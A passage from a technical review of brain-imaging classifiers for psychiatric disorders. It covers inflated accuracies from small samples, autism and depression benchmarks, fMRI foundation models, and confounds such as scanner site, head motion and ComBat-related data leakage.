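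Age is also an unusually favourable case. Every participant has an exact, correct label, the brain changes a great deal over a lifetime, and the networks were trained on 27,538 scans. Psychiatric classifiers have noisier labels, weaker effects and samples that are often a hundred times smaller. These differences make it easier for two networks to reach similar accuracy in different ways, so the reassuring result for age can't be assumed to hold for depression or schizophrenia without repeating the experiment on those conditions.

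## How accurate the classifiers are

Small samples also make it hard to know how well a psychiatric classifier works, which is the first of the five premises. *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages* reports that published accuracies for autism alone range from 60 to 90 percent, depending on the sample size, the brain features and the cross-validation scheme. The highest figures tend to come from small studies, for largely arithmetic reasons.

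### How small studies arrive at high scores

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 35 of 50 test subjects, an accuracy of 70 percent. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 6.5 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 57 to 83 percent. Narrowing the margin of error from 13 points to 3 takes about 900 test subjects.

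Errors of this kind can raise or lower the measured accuracy, so the average of all small studies would be about right if researchers published every one. But if 100 teams each used 50 people to test a classifier whose true accuracy was 60 percent, and only the teams that scored 70 percent or more published, about ten would publish, with an average score of 72 percent. A reader of those papers would overestimate the accuracy by 12 points, even though each team had reported its result honestly.

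The same selection can happen inside one laboratory. A researcher has to choose an atlas of brain regions, a way of correcting for head movement, a type of model and its settings, and will naturally try several combinations. If 20 combinations all have a true accuracy of 60 percent, and their errors on a test set of 50 people are independent, the best will score about 73 percent on average. With 1,000 people, it would score about 63 percent. In practice, the combinations tend to make similar errors, which reduces the inflation, but researchers may try far more than 20.

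The usual safeguard is nested cross-validation. Within each training set, the researcher runs a second round of cross-validation to choose the model and its settings, then scores the chosen model on the outer test set, which played no part in the choice. The safeguard fails if the researcher looks at the outer scores, changes something and reruns the analysis. Winter, Blanke and colleagues note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* that about a quarter of published studies of predictive models in psychiatry include no validation of any kind.

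In *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*, Traut, Heuer and colleagues (2022) give the extreme example of an autism study that reported an accuracy above 95 percent, roughly the rate at which expert clinicians agree on the diagnosis. That study's researchers developed and tested their classifier on 50 people with autism and 42 without.

### A blind competition on autism

In 2018, Traut and colleagues organised an open competition to write a program that could tell people with autism from people without it using brain measurements, with prize money for the ten best entries. They released data from 1,150 people, 549 of them with autism, and kept data from another 967 hidden from the 146 participants. Participants uploaded their code to a server and chose one final entry each, which the organisers trained on the public data and scored on the hidden data.

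The ten best entries, combined into a single predictor, reached an AUC of 0.80. If the predictor's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, this corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 1.2 and an accuracy of about 72 percent. Many weak measures together do much better than any one of them, but still fall short of the *d* of 1.66 that Loth and colleagues calculated for diagnostic use. With a lenient cutoff, the predictor detected 89 percent of autistic people but also flagged half of the controls. With a strict cutoff, it flagged only 3 percent of controls but detected just 25 percent of autistic people.

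Participants knew that only the hidden data counted, so they had good reason to avoid overfitting the public data. Even so, as the weeks passed, scores on the public data climbed without a comparable rise on the hidden data. Final entries with a cross-validated AUC between 0.6 and 0.8 on the public data scored about the same on the hidden data, but those above 0.8 did not keep their advantage. Traut and colleagues attribute this to participants adjusting their methods to noise in the public data. The organisers also discovered afterwards that they had mistakenly included 56 people from a Paris hospital in both datasets, and had to remove them and recalculate the results.

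The predictor did about as well on the remaining people from the Paris hospital, none of whom were in the public data, as on the rest of the hidden set. But when Traut and colleagues tried it on 628 people from a separate European project, EU-AIMS, the AUC fell to 0.72, equivalent to about 66 percent accuracy. They suspect that differences in IQ between the samples caused the drop. The 0.72 figure is more relevant to a clinic considering such a program, because the clinic's patients would also be a new sample that the developers had not planned for.

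More data would help somewhat. When Traut and colleagues trained the ten best methods on progressively larger parts of the public data, accuracy kept rising, and they extrapolated to an AUC of 0.83 with 10,000 people. That gain of 0.03 would require collecting almost nine times as much training data.

### Depression and schizophrenia

In a 2024 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Winter and colleagues examined 856 people with current or past depression and 945 controls. They scanned all participants in Marburg or Münster, using the same protocol and matched scanner settings, and made the diagnoses through structured interviews. This avoids many of the problems of pooling data from hospitals that worked independently. To find a classifier that worked, they combined six types of algorithm with different ways of preparing the data and trained 2.4 million models under nested cross-validation. The inputs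 included brain anatomy, fMRI at rest and during a task, and diffusion imaging, which maps the brain's wiring.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50 percent even when the groups are unequal in size. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 48.1 to 62.0 percent. Resting functional connectivity was the best single type of input, at 61.5 percent, and combining all the types of scan did not improve on it. Neither did limiting the analysis to the 599 patients with current symptoms, to those with repeated episodes, to one sex, or to people aged 24 to 28.

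A genetic risk score reached 58.4 percent accuracy. Two questionnaires, one about maltreatment in childhood and one about current social support, reached about 70.5 percent each, better than any scan. This comparison may slightly overstate the questionnaires' advantage, because depressed people may judge their childhoods and friendships more bleakly. Even so, it is hard to justify an expensive scan that is less informative than a short questionnaire.

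Unreliable diagnoses may explain some of the classifiers' low accuracy. Clinicians often disagree about whether somebody has depression, and Winter and colleagues cite a reliability as low as 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. Classical test theory corrects for this by dividing the correlation between prediction and diagnosis by the square root of the reliability. A balanced accuracy of 61.5 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. Dividing by √0.28 gives 0.43, which converts back to about 72 percent. Winter and colleagues conclude that better diagnoses would help only slightly. Ten points seems more than slight, but 0.28 is a low estimate, probably too low for their own structured interviews, so the true gain is likely to be smaller.

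The classifier made fewer errors on patients with more severe symptoms (a correlation of −0.20 with scores on a standard depression scale), as one would expect if the scans reflected the illness. It also made fewer errors on patients taking more psychiatric medication (−0.21), so it may have been detecting treatment as well as depression.

*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder* (2024), another large test, also found a balanced accuracy of about 62 percent. Accuracy fell to about 52 percent after the researchers harmonised the data, or statistically removed differences between sites. The next section covers how much such differences can contribute to a classifier's performance.

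The most encouraging recent accuracy figure for depression is 73.3 percent, from Chen, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Neurocircuitry-Inspired Hierarchical Graph Causal Attention Networks for Explainable Depression Identification*. The structure of their network, NH-GCAT, follows brain circuits linked to depression. They used resting fMRI from 830 patients and 771 controls at 16 sites. They trained the network on 15 sites and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every site. The 73.3 percent is the average across sites, weighted by the number of people at each. Two earlier networks, CI-GNN and BrainIB, scored 69.2 and 68.8 percent.

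With 1,601 people, the margin of error on the average accuracy is about two points. Accuracy at individual sites varied much more, from 67.8 to 86.5 percent, and the highest figure came from a site with 37 people. NH-GCAT's lead over CI-GNN depends heavily on the largest site, which supplied 479 people and where NH-GCAT scored 73.3 percent and CI-GNN 63.0 percent. Across the other 15 sites, the lead is about 1.4 points.

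The network uses two reference tables, the average functional connectivity of patients and that of controls. Readers who want to rely on the 73.3 percent should also check that these averages come from the training sites alone, because averages that included people from the test site would carry information about their diagnoses.

It is not clear why Chen and colleagues got 73 percent accuracy and Winter and colleagues got 62. The network may have found patterns that the simpler algorithms missed, or the patients at the 16 sites may have been easier to recognise, for example because they were more ill or more heavily medicated. Testing each team's models on the other's data would help to separate these explanations, but neither team did this.

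Schizophrenia is easier to detect, as expected from its larger group differences. In *Multisite Machine Learning Analysis Provides a Robust Structural Imaging Signature of Schizophrenia*, Rozycki and colleagues (2018) pooled structural scans of 941 people from five sites. They reached 76 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.84 without deep learning. When they held out each site in turn, accuracy stayed between 72 and 77 percent.

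### Whether depth helps

Apart from NH-GCAT, these results owe little to deep learning. In the autism competition, several deep networks scored well on the public data but poorly on the hidden data. The entries that also did well on the hidden data mostly used logistic regression or linear support vector machines, which compute a weighted sum of the input measurements. The organisers' sample program was also a linear model of this kind. When they replaced its atlas of 39 brain regions with one of 249, its AUC rose from 0.716 to 0.790, close to the best entry's 0.799.

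A deep network can use patterns that a weighted sum cannot, such as a thin patch of cortex that matters only when the ventricles are also large. Researchers disagree about whether brain scans contain enough of these nonlinear patterns to be useful. *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images* (Schulz, Yeo and colleagues, 2020) compared brain scans with ordinary pictures by training three linear models, three kernel methods and three deep networks on progressively larger samples of each. Kernel methods are an older family that can represent nonlinear patterns of a type fixed in advance.

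On pictures of handwritten digits, the models ranked as expected. With the full training set of 60,000 images, logistic regression was 91.3 percent accurate, the best-known kernel method 96.8 percent and a convolutional network 99.0 percent. The kernel methods began to outperform the linear ones at about 1,000 images, or about 4,000 on photographs of clothing, a harder task. Schulz and colleagues then used scans from UK Biobank to sort people into ten groups by age and sex, matching the ten categories in the image datasets. The three families of models were practically indistinguishable in accuracy at every sample size, for both structural and functional scans. All three were still improving as the sample approached 10,000, which suggests that even the linear models had not yet learned all the simple patterns in the data.

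Abrol and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, objected that such comparisons deprive deep networks of their main advantage, the ability to learn their own features. Much of the brain data in the earlier study had already been reduced to summaries, such as the volumes of regions and the strengths of connections. When Abrol and colleagues trained three-dimensional CNNs on whole structural images instead, the networks clearly outperformed standard methods and gained more from additional data.

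The two results are compatible, because nonlinear patterns may be present in the full image but largely absent from the summaries. But neither study shows much about psychiatry, because age and sex have large effects on the brain and their labels are almost always right. In depression, the effects are smaller and the labels are less reliable, and studies rarely have 10,000 scans.

Dufumier, Gori and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to diagnosis in *Exploring the potential of representation and transfer learning for anatomical neuroimaging*, using structural scans from many sites to detect schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and autism. Deep networks trained from random starting weights did about as well as standard methods on all three. They also relied on much the same brain regions as the linear models, so they had apparently not learned anything very different.

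The results changed when the team first pretrained the networks, without diagnostic labels, on about 10,000 scans of healthy people and averaged the predictions of several networks, a technique called a deep ensemble. With both steps, the networks did much better than the standard methods on two of the three disorders, both on held-out people from the same sites and on external data, but had no such advantage on the third. The clinical datasets had at most about 1,000 people each, a size many research groups can obtain.

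This is the best argument so far for deep learning in psychiatric imaging, though it supports pretraining rather than depth. A network trained only on a few hundred patients has to learn what a brain looks like and what the illness does to it from the same scans. If it has already learned what a brain looks like from healthy people, it can use all the patients to learn the effects of the illness. The ensemble makes the result somewhat harder to interpret, since averaging several models tends to improve predictions however the researchers trained them.

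Chen and colleagues' results on depression bear only indirectly on the dispute, because the study compared NH-GCAT with 16 other models that were all neural networks. A logistic regression on the same connectivity tables would have shown how much of the 73 percent accuracy required a network.

### Foundation models against a table of correlations

Lane and colleagues included such a baseline in BRAINMARKS, an open benchmark for fMRI foundation models that they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Earlier teams had tested their models on different groups of people, with different preprocessing, so their published scores were not comparable. BRAINMARKS evaluates every model on the same people with the same test. It covers six earlier models and the three versions of Lane and colleagues' own CortexMAE, one for each input format.

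For diagnosis, Lane and colleagues used resting scans of five to seven minutes from 826 people for autism and 430 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They used linear probing, which meant training a logistic regression on each frozen model's averaged activations. They averaged the balanced accuracy over 100 random divisions into training and test sets. As a baseline, they applied the same logistic regression directly to each person's functional connectivity among 400 regions.

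For mental states, BRAINMARKS includes the 21-task test from the previous section and a test in which models had to identify which of 24 kinds of object, such as a zebra or a pizza, a volunteer was looking at. Both tested the models on people who were not in the training set. The scores for both are plain accuracy, and always choosing the most common answer would give 17 percent on the tasks and 7 percent on the objects.

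| Model | Autism | ADHD | Which of 21 tasks | Which of 24 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity baseline | 59.8 | 57.0 | 82.4 | 7.4 |
| SwiFT | 53.7 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 7.7 |
| BrainLM | 48.5 | 60.2 | 92.5 | 22.3 |
| Brain-JEPA | 52.6 | 59.1 | 73.6 | 9.7 |
| BrainHarmonix-F | 50.4 | 59.9 | 94.4 | 23.8 |
| NeuroSTORM | 53.5 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 12.2 |
| Brain-Semantoks | 57.3 | 59.7 | 89.8 | 15.3 |
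| CortexMAE, regions | 62.0 | 56.8 | 97.5 | 27.5 |
| CortexMAE, flat map | 61.4 | 59.2 | 98.9 | 31.0 |
| CortexMAE, voxels | 60.4 | 58.8 | 96.2 | 27.7 |

All six earlier models did worse than the baseline, a plain table of correlations, on autism but slightly better on ADHD. The version of CortexMAE that did best on autism did worst on ADHD. Lane and colleagues regard a gain as robust only if it exceeds three standard deviations. By that rule, NeuroSTORM's 61.1 percent on ADHD is the only diagnostic score in the results table that beats the baseline.

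Even that exception is doubtful. NeuroSTORM's developers apparently skipped rescaling each voxel's signal over time, a step that removes the voxel's fixed brightness. When Lane and colleagues added this step, NeuroSTORM's score on ADHD fell to 57.7 percent, about the same as the baseline. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from anatomy visible in the functional images. But SwiFT's score on ADHD rose from 59.2 to 61.5 percent with the same step, so it is more likely that differences of two or three points on this dataset mean very little.

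The gains in decoding mental states are much larger. The flat-map CortexMAE identified the object 31.0 percent of the time, while the connectivity baseline did no better than guessing. Most of the earlier models also beat the baseline, and those that did badly had mostly skipped the rescaling step. Lane and colleagues also tried a network pretrained only on ordinary videos. It scored 95.8 percent on tasks and 24.3 percent on objects, beating all six earlier fMRI models, but it did no better than they did on autism or ADHD. A model that processes video well can evidently decode mental states well without having learned anything specific about brains.

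Sample size explains part of the contrast. The tests of mental state used about 5,000 clips each, whereas a single test set for ADHD had 65 people. Averaging over 100 random splits removes the effect of any one split, but the result still depends on which 430 people were in the dataset, and this leaves an uncertainty of roughly five points. If a foundation model were truly two points better than the baseline at detecting ADHD, the difference would probably go unnoticed.

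But small samples cannot be the whole explanation. In the benchmark's age test, which included 560 people, NeuroSTORM beat the baseline by eleven points and the voxel version of CortexMAE beat it by about eight. If pretraining had improved the diagnosis of autism or ADHD by that much, the gain should also have been visible, since those tests included a similar number of people.

Lane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tailor the removal of nuisance signals, such as those from head movement, to each model. They also kept the models frozen, and fine-tuning might have improved performance. This may be one reason their results differ from those of Dufumier and colleagues, who used structural rather than functional scans.

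In *CoFlu-Brain*, Sui, Xia and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on functional connectivity from 13,444 people. They split each recording in two, computed a connectivity table from each part, and trained the network to predict its representation of the second table from the first. With its weights frozen, the network outperformed four released models on eight of nine tasks, which included predicting sex, age, autism, ADHD and Alzheimer's disease.

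CoFlu-Brain had a small lead on the psychiatric tasks. Its accuracy was 56.0 percent on autism and 59.0 percent on ADHD, each about one point above the best competitor. The autism test had only 173 people. Sui and colleagues pretrained their network three times from different random starts, and its F1 scores on autism, which combine precision and sensitivity, were 60, 56 and 51 percent. The random start therefore mattered several times more than the choice between CoFlu-Brain and the runner-up. CoFlu-Brain had a large lead in predicting age. Its predictions correlated with true age at 0.64 in one dataset, where no competitor exceeded 0.45.

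Sui and colleagues' comparison does not include a plain connectivity baseline. This matters more than usual because connectivity tables are the network's only input. Without a logistic regression on the same tables, one can't tell whether the pretraining added anything. The baseline in BRAINMARKS scored 59.8 percent on autism and 57.0 percent on ADHD, which is above CoFlu-Brain on autism and slightly below it on ADHD. The two studies selected different people and measured accuracy slightly differently, so this comparison is only a rough guide. Both teams tested the released version of BrainLM, for example, and its accuracy on ADHD was 60.2 percent in BRAINMARKS and 52.4 percent in Sui and colleagues' comparison. That gap of about eight points is larger than almost any gain that developers of new models report on these disorders.

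### What a positive result would mean

Suppose a family doctor screens 1,000 patients for depression using a classifier with 70 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, which is better than most of the results above. If 5 percent of the patients are depressed, the classifier detects 35 of those 50. It also flags 30 percent of the other 950, which is 285 people. Only 35 of the 320 positive results, or about 11 percent, are correct.

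In general, the share of positive results that are correct is

*Se* · *π* / (*Se* · *π* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *π*)),

where *Se* is the sensitivity, *Sp* the specificity and *π* the prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disorder. A positive scan would raise a patient's probability of being depressed from 5 to 11 percent, and a negative one would lower it from 5 to about 2 percent. Neither would tell the doctor much about what to do next, and the 285 false alarms would all need an interview.

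A stricter cutoff helps only to a limited extent. At its strict setting, the autism competition's predictor detected 25 percent of cases and wrongly flagged 3 percent of controls. At the same prevalence, about 31 percent of its positive results would be correct, and three quarters of the people with the disorder would get a negative result.

A positive result is more likely to be correct in a specialist clinic. If half of the people referred there have the disorder, 70 percent of positive results are correct. But the accuracy figures are less likely to hold there, because researchers measured them by comparing patients with healthy volunteers. The psychiatrist usually needs to know whether a distressed person has depression, bipolar disorder or an anxiety disorder, and a classifier trained to separate depressed people from healthy ones was not built to make that distinction.

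## Scanners, movement and medication as confounds

An accuracy figure shows how often a classifier is right, but not why. Suppose hospital A scanned 90 patients and 10 controls, and hospital B scanned 10 patients and 90 controls. A classifier that recognised only the scanner, and labelled everyone from hospital A a patient and everyone from hospital B a control, would be 90 percent accurate. At a third hospital, it would do no better than guessing.

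The hospital is a confound here whether or not anyone trains a model, and it becomes a shortcut once a model relies on the look of hospital A's images. Data leakage occurs when information about the test participants reaches the training process. If hospital A had scanned some patients twice, for example, and a researcher put one scan in the training set and the other in the test set, the model could score well by recognising individuals. A shortcut can produce 90 percent accuracy even when the researcher keeps every test participant out of training, if the test participants come from the same two hospitals.

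### What a scanner leaves in the image

Scanners differ in make, magnetic field strength and receiving coil, and hospitals choose their own settings. These differences affect the contrast between tissues, the evenness of the brightness and the geometry of the image. In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) tested whether such differences remain detectable when scanners and settings are similar. They matched 296 people from each of two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, for age and sex. Both studies used Siemens scanners of the same field strength with similar settings. After standard preprocessing, the images looked alike, but a classifier could identify which study a scan came from with 97 percent accuracy. Aligning the brains more closely to the template raised this to 99 percent, possibly because resampling leaves a trace in the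 images.

They then trained the same type of classifier to distinguish women from men. With equal numbers of each sex in both studies, it was 83 percent accurate. When all the women came from Cam-CAN and all the men from UK Biobank, it was 95 percent accurate. Closer alignment removes differences in brain size, a real clue to sex, and accuracy fell to 80 percent in the balanced sample but rose to 99 percent in the confounded one. With the same alignment, a classifier trained on UK Biobank was only 62 percent accurate on Cam-CAN.

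A scanner's effect on an image can be detected even at very low resolution. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank scans from six sites to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels. A simple classifier then identified the site with about 96 percent balanced accuracy (chance is 17 percent). From the same images, it identified people's sex about 67 percent of the time. Rahbar had not removed the skull or corrected the uneven brightness, which made identifying the site easier than in Glocker and colleagues' study.

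Correcting the brightness of scans does not stop a network from identifying the site that produced them. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained a CNN of the kind Peng and colleagues used for age to say which of 41 sites had produced a scan. It was right 85 percent of the time, both before and after they matched every scan's brightness to a reference image. They also gave a network only maps of how much each part of a brain had to stretch or shrink to fit a template. These maps contain shape but no brightness, and the network was right 54 percent of the time. This network may have used differences between the people as well as between the scanners, since sites recruit people of different ages.

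In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (2019), Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues separated these two sources by scanning the same nine healthy men at 12 sites in Japan. Any consistent difference between sites in these men's scans had to come from the equipment or its settings. They combined these scans with data from patients and controls to estimate how much each factor shifts functional connectivity. The table gives the standard deviation of the shifts across 35,778 connections.

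| Factor | Typical shift in a connection |
|---|---|
| Differences between individuals | 0.066 |
| Scanner and settings | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Which people a site recruited | 0.021 to 0.027 |

A change of scanner alters the connectivity table at least as much as a psychiatric disorder does. The most important setting was the direction in which the scanner encodes position in the image. The shifts between scanners partly resembled those associated with the disorders, and one site's pattern had an absolute correlation of 0.31 with the pattern for depression. All the autistic participants came from a single site, so the figure for autism includes anything unusual about the people that site recruited.

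### Head movement

A structural scan takes about five minutes, and nobody lies perfectly still. *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* describes the resulting blurring, ghost images and fine concentric arcs, and cites evidence that movement lowers estimates of grey matter volume. In functional scans, a movement changes the signal in many regions at once, which can make unrelated regions look connected.

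*Tourette syndrome research highlights 2015* describes an experiment in which researchers scanned 12 healthy adults while they lay still, nodded or shook their heads. Even when trying to keep still, the volunteers moved about 3 millimetres per minute. Each millimetre per minute of movement reduced the measured grey matter volume by about 0.7 percent, and movement still had an effect after the researchers discarded the scans that failed a strict quality check.

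Patients on average move more than controls, as Gilmore, Buser and Hanson (2021) note in *Variations in structural MRI quality significantly impact commonly used measures*. The review *Neuroimaging in schizophrenia* reports that people with schizophrenia have about 2 percent less grey matter than controls and move more in the scanner. If each millimetre per minute of movement lowers measured grey matter by 0.7 percent, about 3 millimetres per minute of extra movement would produce a 2 percent deficit in people whose brains were identical. The review gives a larger deficit, about 7 percent, for frontal and temporal regions. Producing that would take about 10 millimetres per minute, or somewhat less in the temporal lobes, where movement has some of its largest effects. Movement is therefore unlikely to account for the whole difference, but a network could still distinguish patients from controls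 by detecting the blur it causes.

Researchers often can't check for this, because ordinary structural scans include no direct record of movement. Savalia, Agres and colleagues (2016), in *Motion‐related artifacts in structural brain images revealed with independent estimates*, instead estimated movement from functional scans of the same 266 adults. People who moved a lot in one scan tended to move a lot in others, and movement increased with age. Few studies take such precautions. *Bias in Structural MRI Correlates of Delay Discounting due to Head Motion* found that none of the 14 studies it reviewed, which related brain structure to people's preference for immediate rewards, had corrected for movement.

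### Age and sex

Networks can estimate age to within a few years and recognise sex almost perfectly, so they can exploit any imbalance in either between patients and controls. The clearest case comes from a 2011 competition to classify 197 people as controls or as having one of two subtypes of ADHD from resting fMRI. Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012), in *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, reported that their entry achieved the highest accuracy of 21 teams, 62.5 percent, without using the scans. It was a logistic regression on site, age, sex, handedness and IQ.

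This worked because sex and site were unevenly distributed in the training data. Girls and women made up 48 percent of controls but only 17 percent of participants with the combined subtype of ADHD, and two sites had supplied a quarter of the controls and no one with ADHD. The winning score was still only slightly better than labelling everyone a control, which would have been right for 55 percent of the test participants whose diagnoses the organisers later released. But any classifier that scored 60 percent from the scans could have done so by recognising sex and site. Training a second classifier on the confounds alone, as Brown and colleagues did, is an easy way to check how much of the accuracy they could account for.

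### Matching and regression

Researchers can match the groups by choosing patients and controls with the same mix of ages, sexes and sites. The scans still carry traces of the site, but these no longer help a classifier tell the groups apart. In Glocker and colleagues' balanced sample, for example, recognising the study from the scan would not have helped the classifier tell women from men. Matching forces researchers to discard people, including everyone from a site that scanned no controls. They can also match only on what they recorded, which often leaves out movement.

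Regression adjusts for age and sex without excluding participants. Researchers estimate how each brain measure changes with these variables, usually in controls alone so that the illness doesn't affect the estimate, and subtract the predicted value from each person's measurement. This fails when the assumed relation is wrong. If a volume declines slowly until late middle age and then quickly, subtracting a straight line leaves a curved relation with age, which a flexible classifier can still use to identify older people.

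### ComBat, and why it can remove the disorder

The usual correction for site is ComBat, which geneticists developed to combine batches of laboratory measurements. It rescales each site's data to a common mean and spread. For each brain measure, it assumes that a person scanned at site *i* has the value

*y* = *α* + *Xβ* + *γ*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ*ε*,

where *α* is the overall average, *Xβ* is the effect of the characteristics that the researcher wants to preserve, such as age, *γ*ᵢ is the site's shift, *δ*ᵢ is its spread and *ε* is the person's own deviation. After estimating these quantities, it replaces *y* with

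*y*′ = *α* + *Xβ* + (*y* − *α* − *Xβ* − *γ*ᵢ) / *δ*ᵢ.

ComBat works well if the sites have similar mixes of patients and controls. Suppose instead that hospital A scanned only patients and hospital B only controls. Let the true average thickness of a patch of cortex be 2.44 mm in patients and 2.50 mm in controls, and let hospital A's scanner read 0.10 mm too high. The measured averages will be 2.54 mm at A and 2.50 mm at B. No calculation can split this difference of 0.04 mm into a scanner error of +0.10 and an effect of illness of −0.06, because infinitely many other pairs of numbers also add up to 0.04. If ComBat assigns the difference to the hospital, the effect of illness disappears from the data. If it assigns the difference to the illness, patients will seem to have a thicker cortex than controls.

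Having some controls at hospital A helps, because their average of 2.60 mm shows the scanner's error, but ComBat benefits only if it takes diagnosis into account. With 90 patients and 10 controls at A, and the reverse at B, a version that ignores diagnosis would shrink the overall gap between patients and controls from 0.06 mm to about 0.02 mm. Yamashita and colleagues object to the common harmonisation methods because these methods remove real differences between the people at each site along with the scanner's effects. Their alternative subtracts only the differences they measured in the travelling volunteers. It reduced the scanner effects by 29 percent, so much of the problem remained, and it requires volunteers to visit every scanner.

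ComBat also adjusts each measure separately, so it can miss scanner differences in how measures vary together. *Removing scanner effects with a multivariate latent approach* compared ComBat with CovBat and RELIEF, which address this, on a large dataset of American children. RELIEF made sites hardest to tell apart, but its advantage was smaller than its developers had reported.

### How harmonisation leaks

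Many researchers run ComBat on the whole dataset and then split it into training and test sets. This leaks information between the sets, because ComBat uses the test participants' data to estimate the site averages it subtracts from everyone's data. The leak is worse if the researcher sets ComBat to preserve diagnosis. ComBat then estimates the effect of diagnosis partly from the test participants' own diagnoses and adds it back to each patient's data, so the classifier can find a difference in the test set that the correction helped to create.

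*Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* confirmed, on simulated data and on scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites, that harmonising data before splitting them into training and test sets inflates performance. In the simulations the inflation was worse at small sites, as one would expect, since each person at a site of ten contributes a tenth of its average. The remedy is to estimate ComBat's parameters from the training data within each fold of cross-validation and apply them to the test data. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* treats this as the gold standard.

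When diagnosis and site are correlated, ComBat needs to know the diagnosis to preserve its effect in a test scan, but the diagnosis is what the classifier is supposed to predict. Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies*, show that existing ways of combining harmonisation with machine learning either leak data, leave site effects in place or weaken real associations. Their method, MIRTH, predicts the missing outcomes of the test participants and uses the predictions to harmonise the scans. It avoided inflated accuracy in simulations and in data from studies of Alzheimer's disease and ageing. Predicting the missing diagnoses would probably be harder in depression, because the scans carry much less information about the diagnosis.

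### Training a network to ignore the site

Adversarial training deals with the site inside the network. A second classifier tries to name the site from the network's representation, while the network learns to predict the diagnosis and to defeat this classifier. The network minimises

*L*(diagnosis) − *λL*(site),

where each *L* is a loss and *λ* sets how heavily the site counts. If training succeeds, the second classifier can do no better than guess.

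However, a stronger classifier might still identify the site when a weaker one fails. Other deep learning methods rewrite the scans themselves in a common style, but these also leave traces of the site. In *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement*, balanced accuracy for recognising the site fell from 92 percent to between 61 and 77 percent. Entanglement of site and diagnosis is again a problem. If most patients come from hospital A, any representation that predicts the diagnosis also predicts the hospital, so the two parts of the loss conflict.

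Removing information about the scanning site from a network can also damage its information about anatomy. In all five stages of a pretrained network, Rahbar deleted the directions that best predicted the site. The overlap between the network's outlines of brain structures and the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match. Deleting the same number of random directions left the overlap at 0.83.

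### Holding out whole sites

The most direct test for a site shortcut is leave-one-site-out testing, in which each site in turn serves as the test set. A model trained on scans from hospitals A and B, for example, is tested on scans from hospital C, where the differences it learned between A and B can't help it.

The ENIGMA consortium applied this idea to depression. Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, analysed 152 measures of the thickness, area and volume of brain regions in 2,288 patients and 3,077 controls from 30 cohorts. They divided the participants into ten folds in two ways. Their eight models had balanced accuracies of 61 to 64 percent when every site was spread across all the folds, but only 50 to 53 percent when each site was confined to one fold, so that the models were always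 tested on new sites.

*Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 7,012 people from 31 sites, replaced the regional averages with detailed maps of the cortex's thickness and folding. The study compared a linear support vector machine (SVM) with DenseNet, a CNN. The table gives balanced accuracies in percent from both studies.

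| Data and model | Sites mixed | Sites mixed, ComBat | New sites | New sites, ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional measures, linear SVM | 61.6 | 52.4 | 51.2 | 51.9 |
| Regional measures, nonlinear SVM | 63.9 | 52.5 | 51.3 | 51.5 |
| Cortical maps, linear SVM | 55.1 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| Cortical maps, DenseNet | 57.8 | 56.1 | 51.2 | 50.8 |

The fall in accuracy after ComBat is ambiguous, because the correction did not preserve differences related to diagnosis and may have removed real signs of depression. The fall at new sites is also ambiguous, since a real sign might not carry over to an unfamiliar scanner. Two further analyses by Belov and colleagues avoid both objections. In the first, they kept the sites mixed but equalised the numbers of patients and controls within each site, which meant dropping four cohorts that contained only patients. Accuracy fell from 61 to 53 percent.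 In the second, they trained and tested within single sites, and accuracy in the larger cohorts was 50 to 55 percent. Most of the original accuracy above chance therefore came from recognising sites with a high or low share of patients.

After ComBat, DenseNet's accuracy was 56.1 percent, well above its accuracy on new sites. ComBat adjusted each point on the cortex separately, so DenseNet may still have recognised sites from patterns across many points.

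These results cover brain structure in depression, and site effects do not explain every positive finding. The 72 to 77 percent for schizophrenia and Chen and colleagues' 73 percent for depression from fMRI come from tests on held-out sites. Such tests are reliable only if researchers make no choices based on the held-out site. *M2LG-DG* (2026), which presents a classifier for depression, therefore excluded each test site from model selection as well as from training.

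A model may also score poorly at a new site because the people there differ from those in its training data. The average age in Belov and colleagues' cohorts ranged from about 15 to 73, and Yamashita and colleagues found evidence that each site recruits from its own subpopulation. More varied training data may help with differences in both people and scanners. Leonardsen, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural networks learn general and clinically relevant representations*, trained CNNs to predict age on 53,542 scans from many sources, and the networks also performed well on scanners not used in training. But this approach may work less well for depression, which affects the brain much less than age does.

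### Medication and length of illness

Leave-one-site-out testing can't reveal a confound that occurs in patients at every site. At most hospitals, patients move more than controls and many of them take medication.

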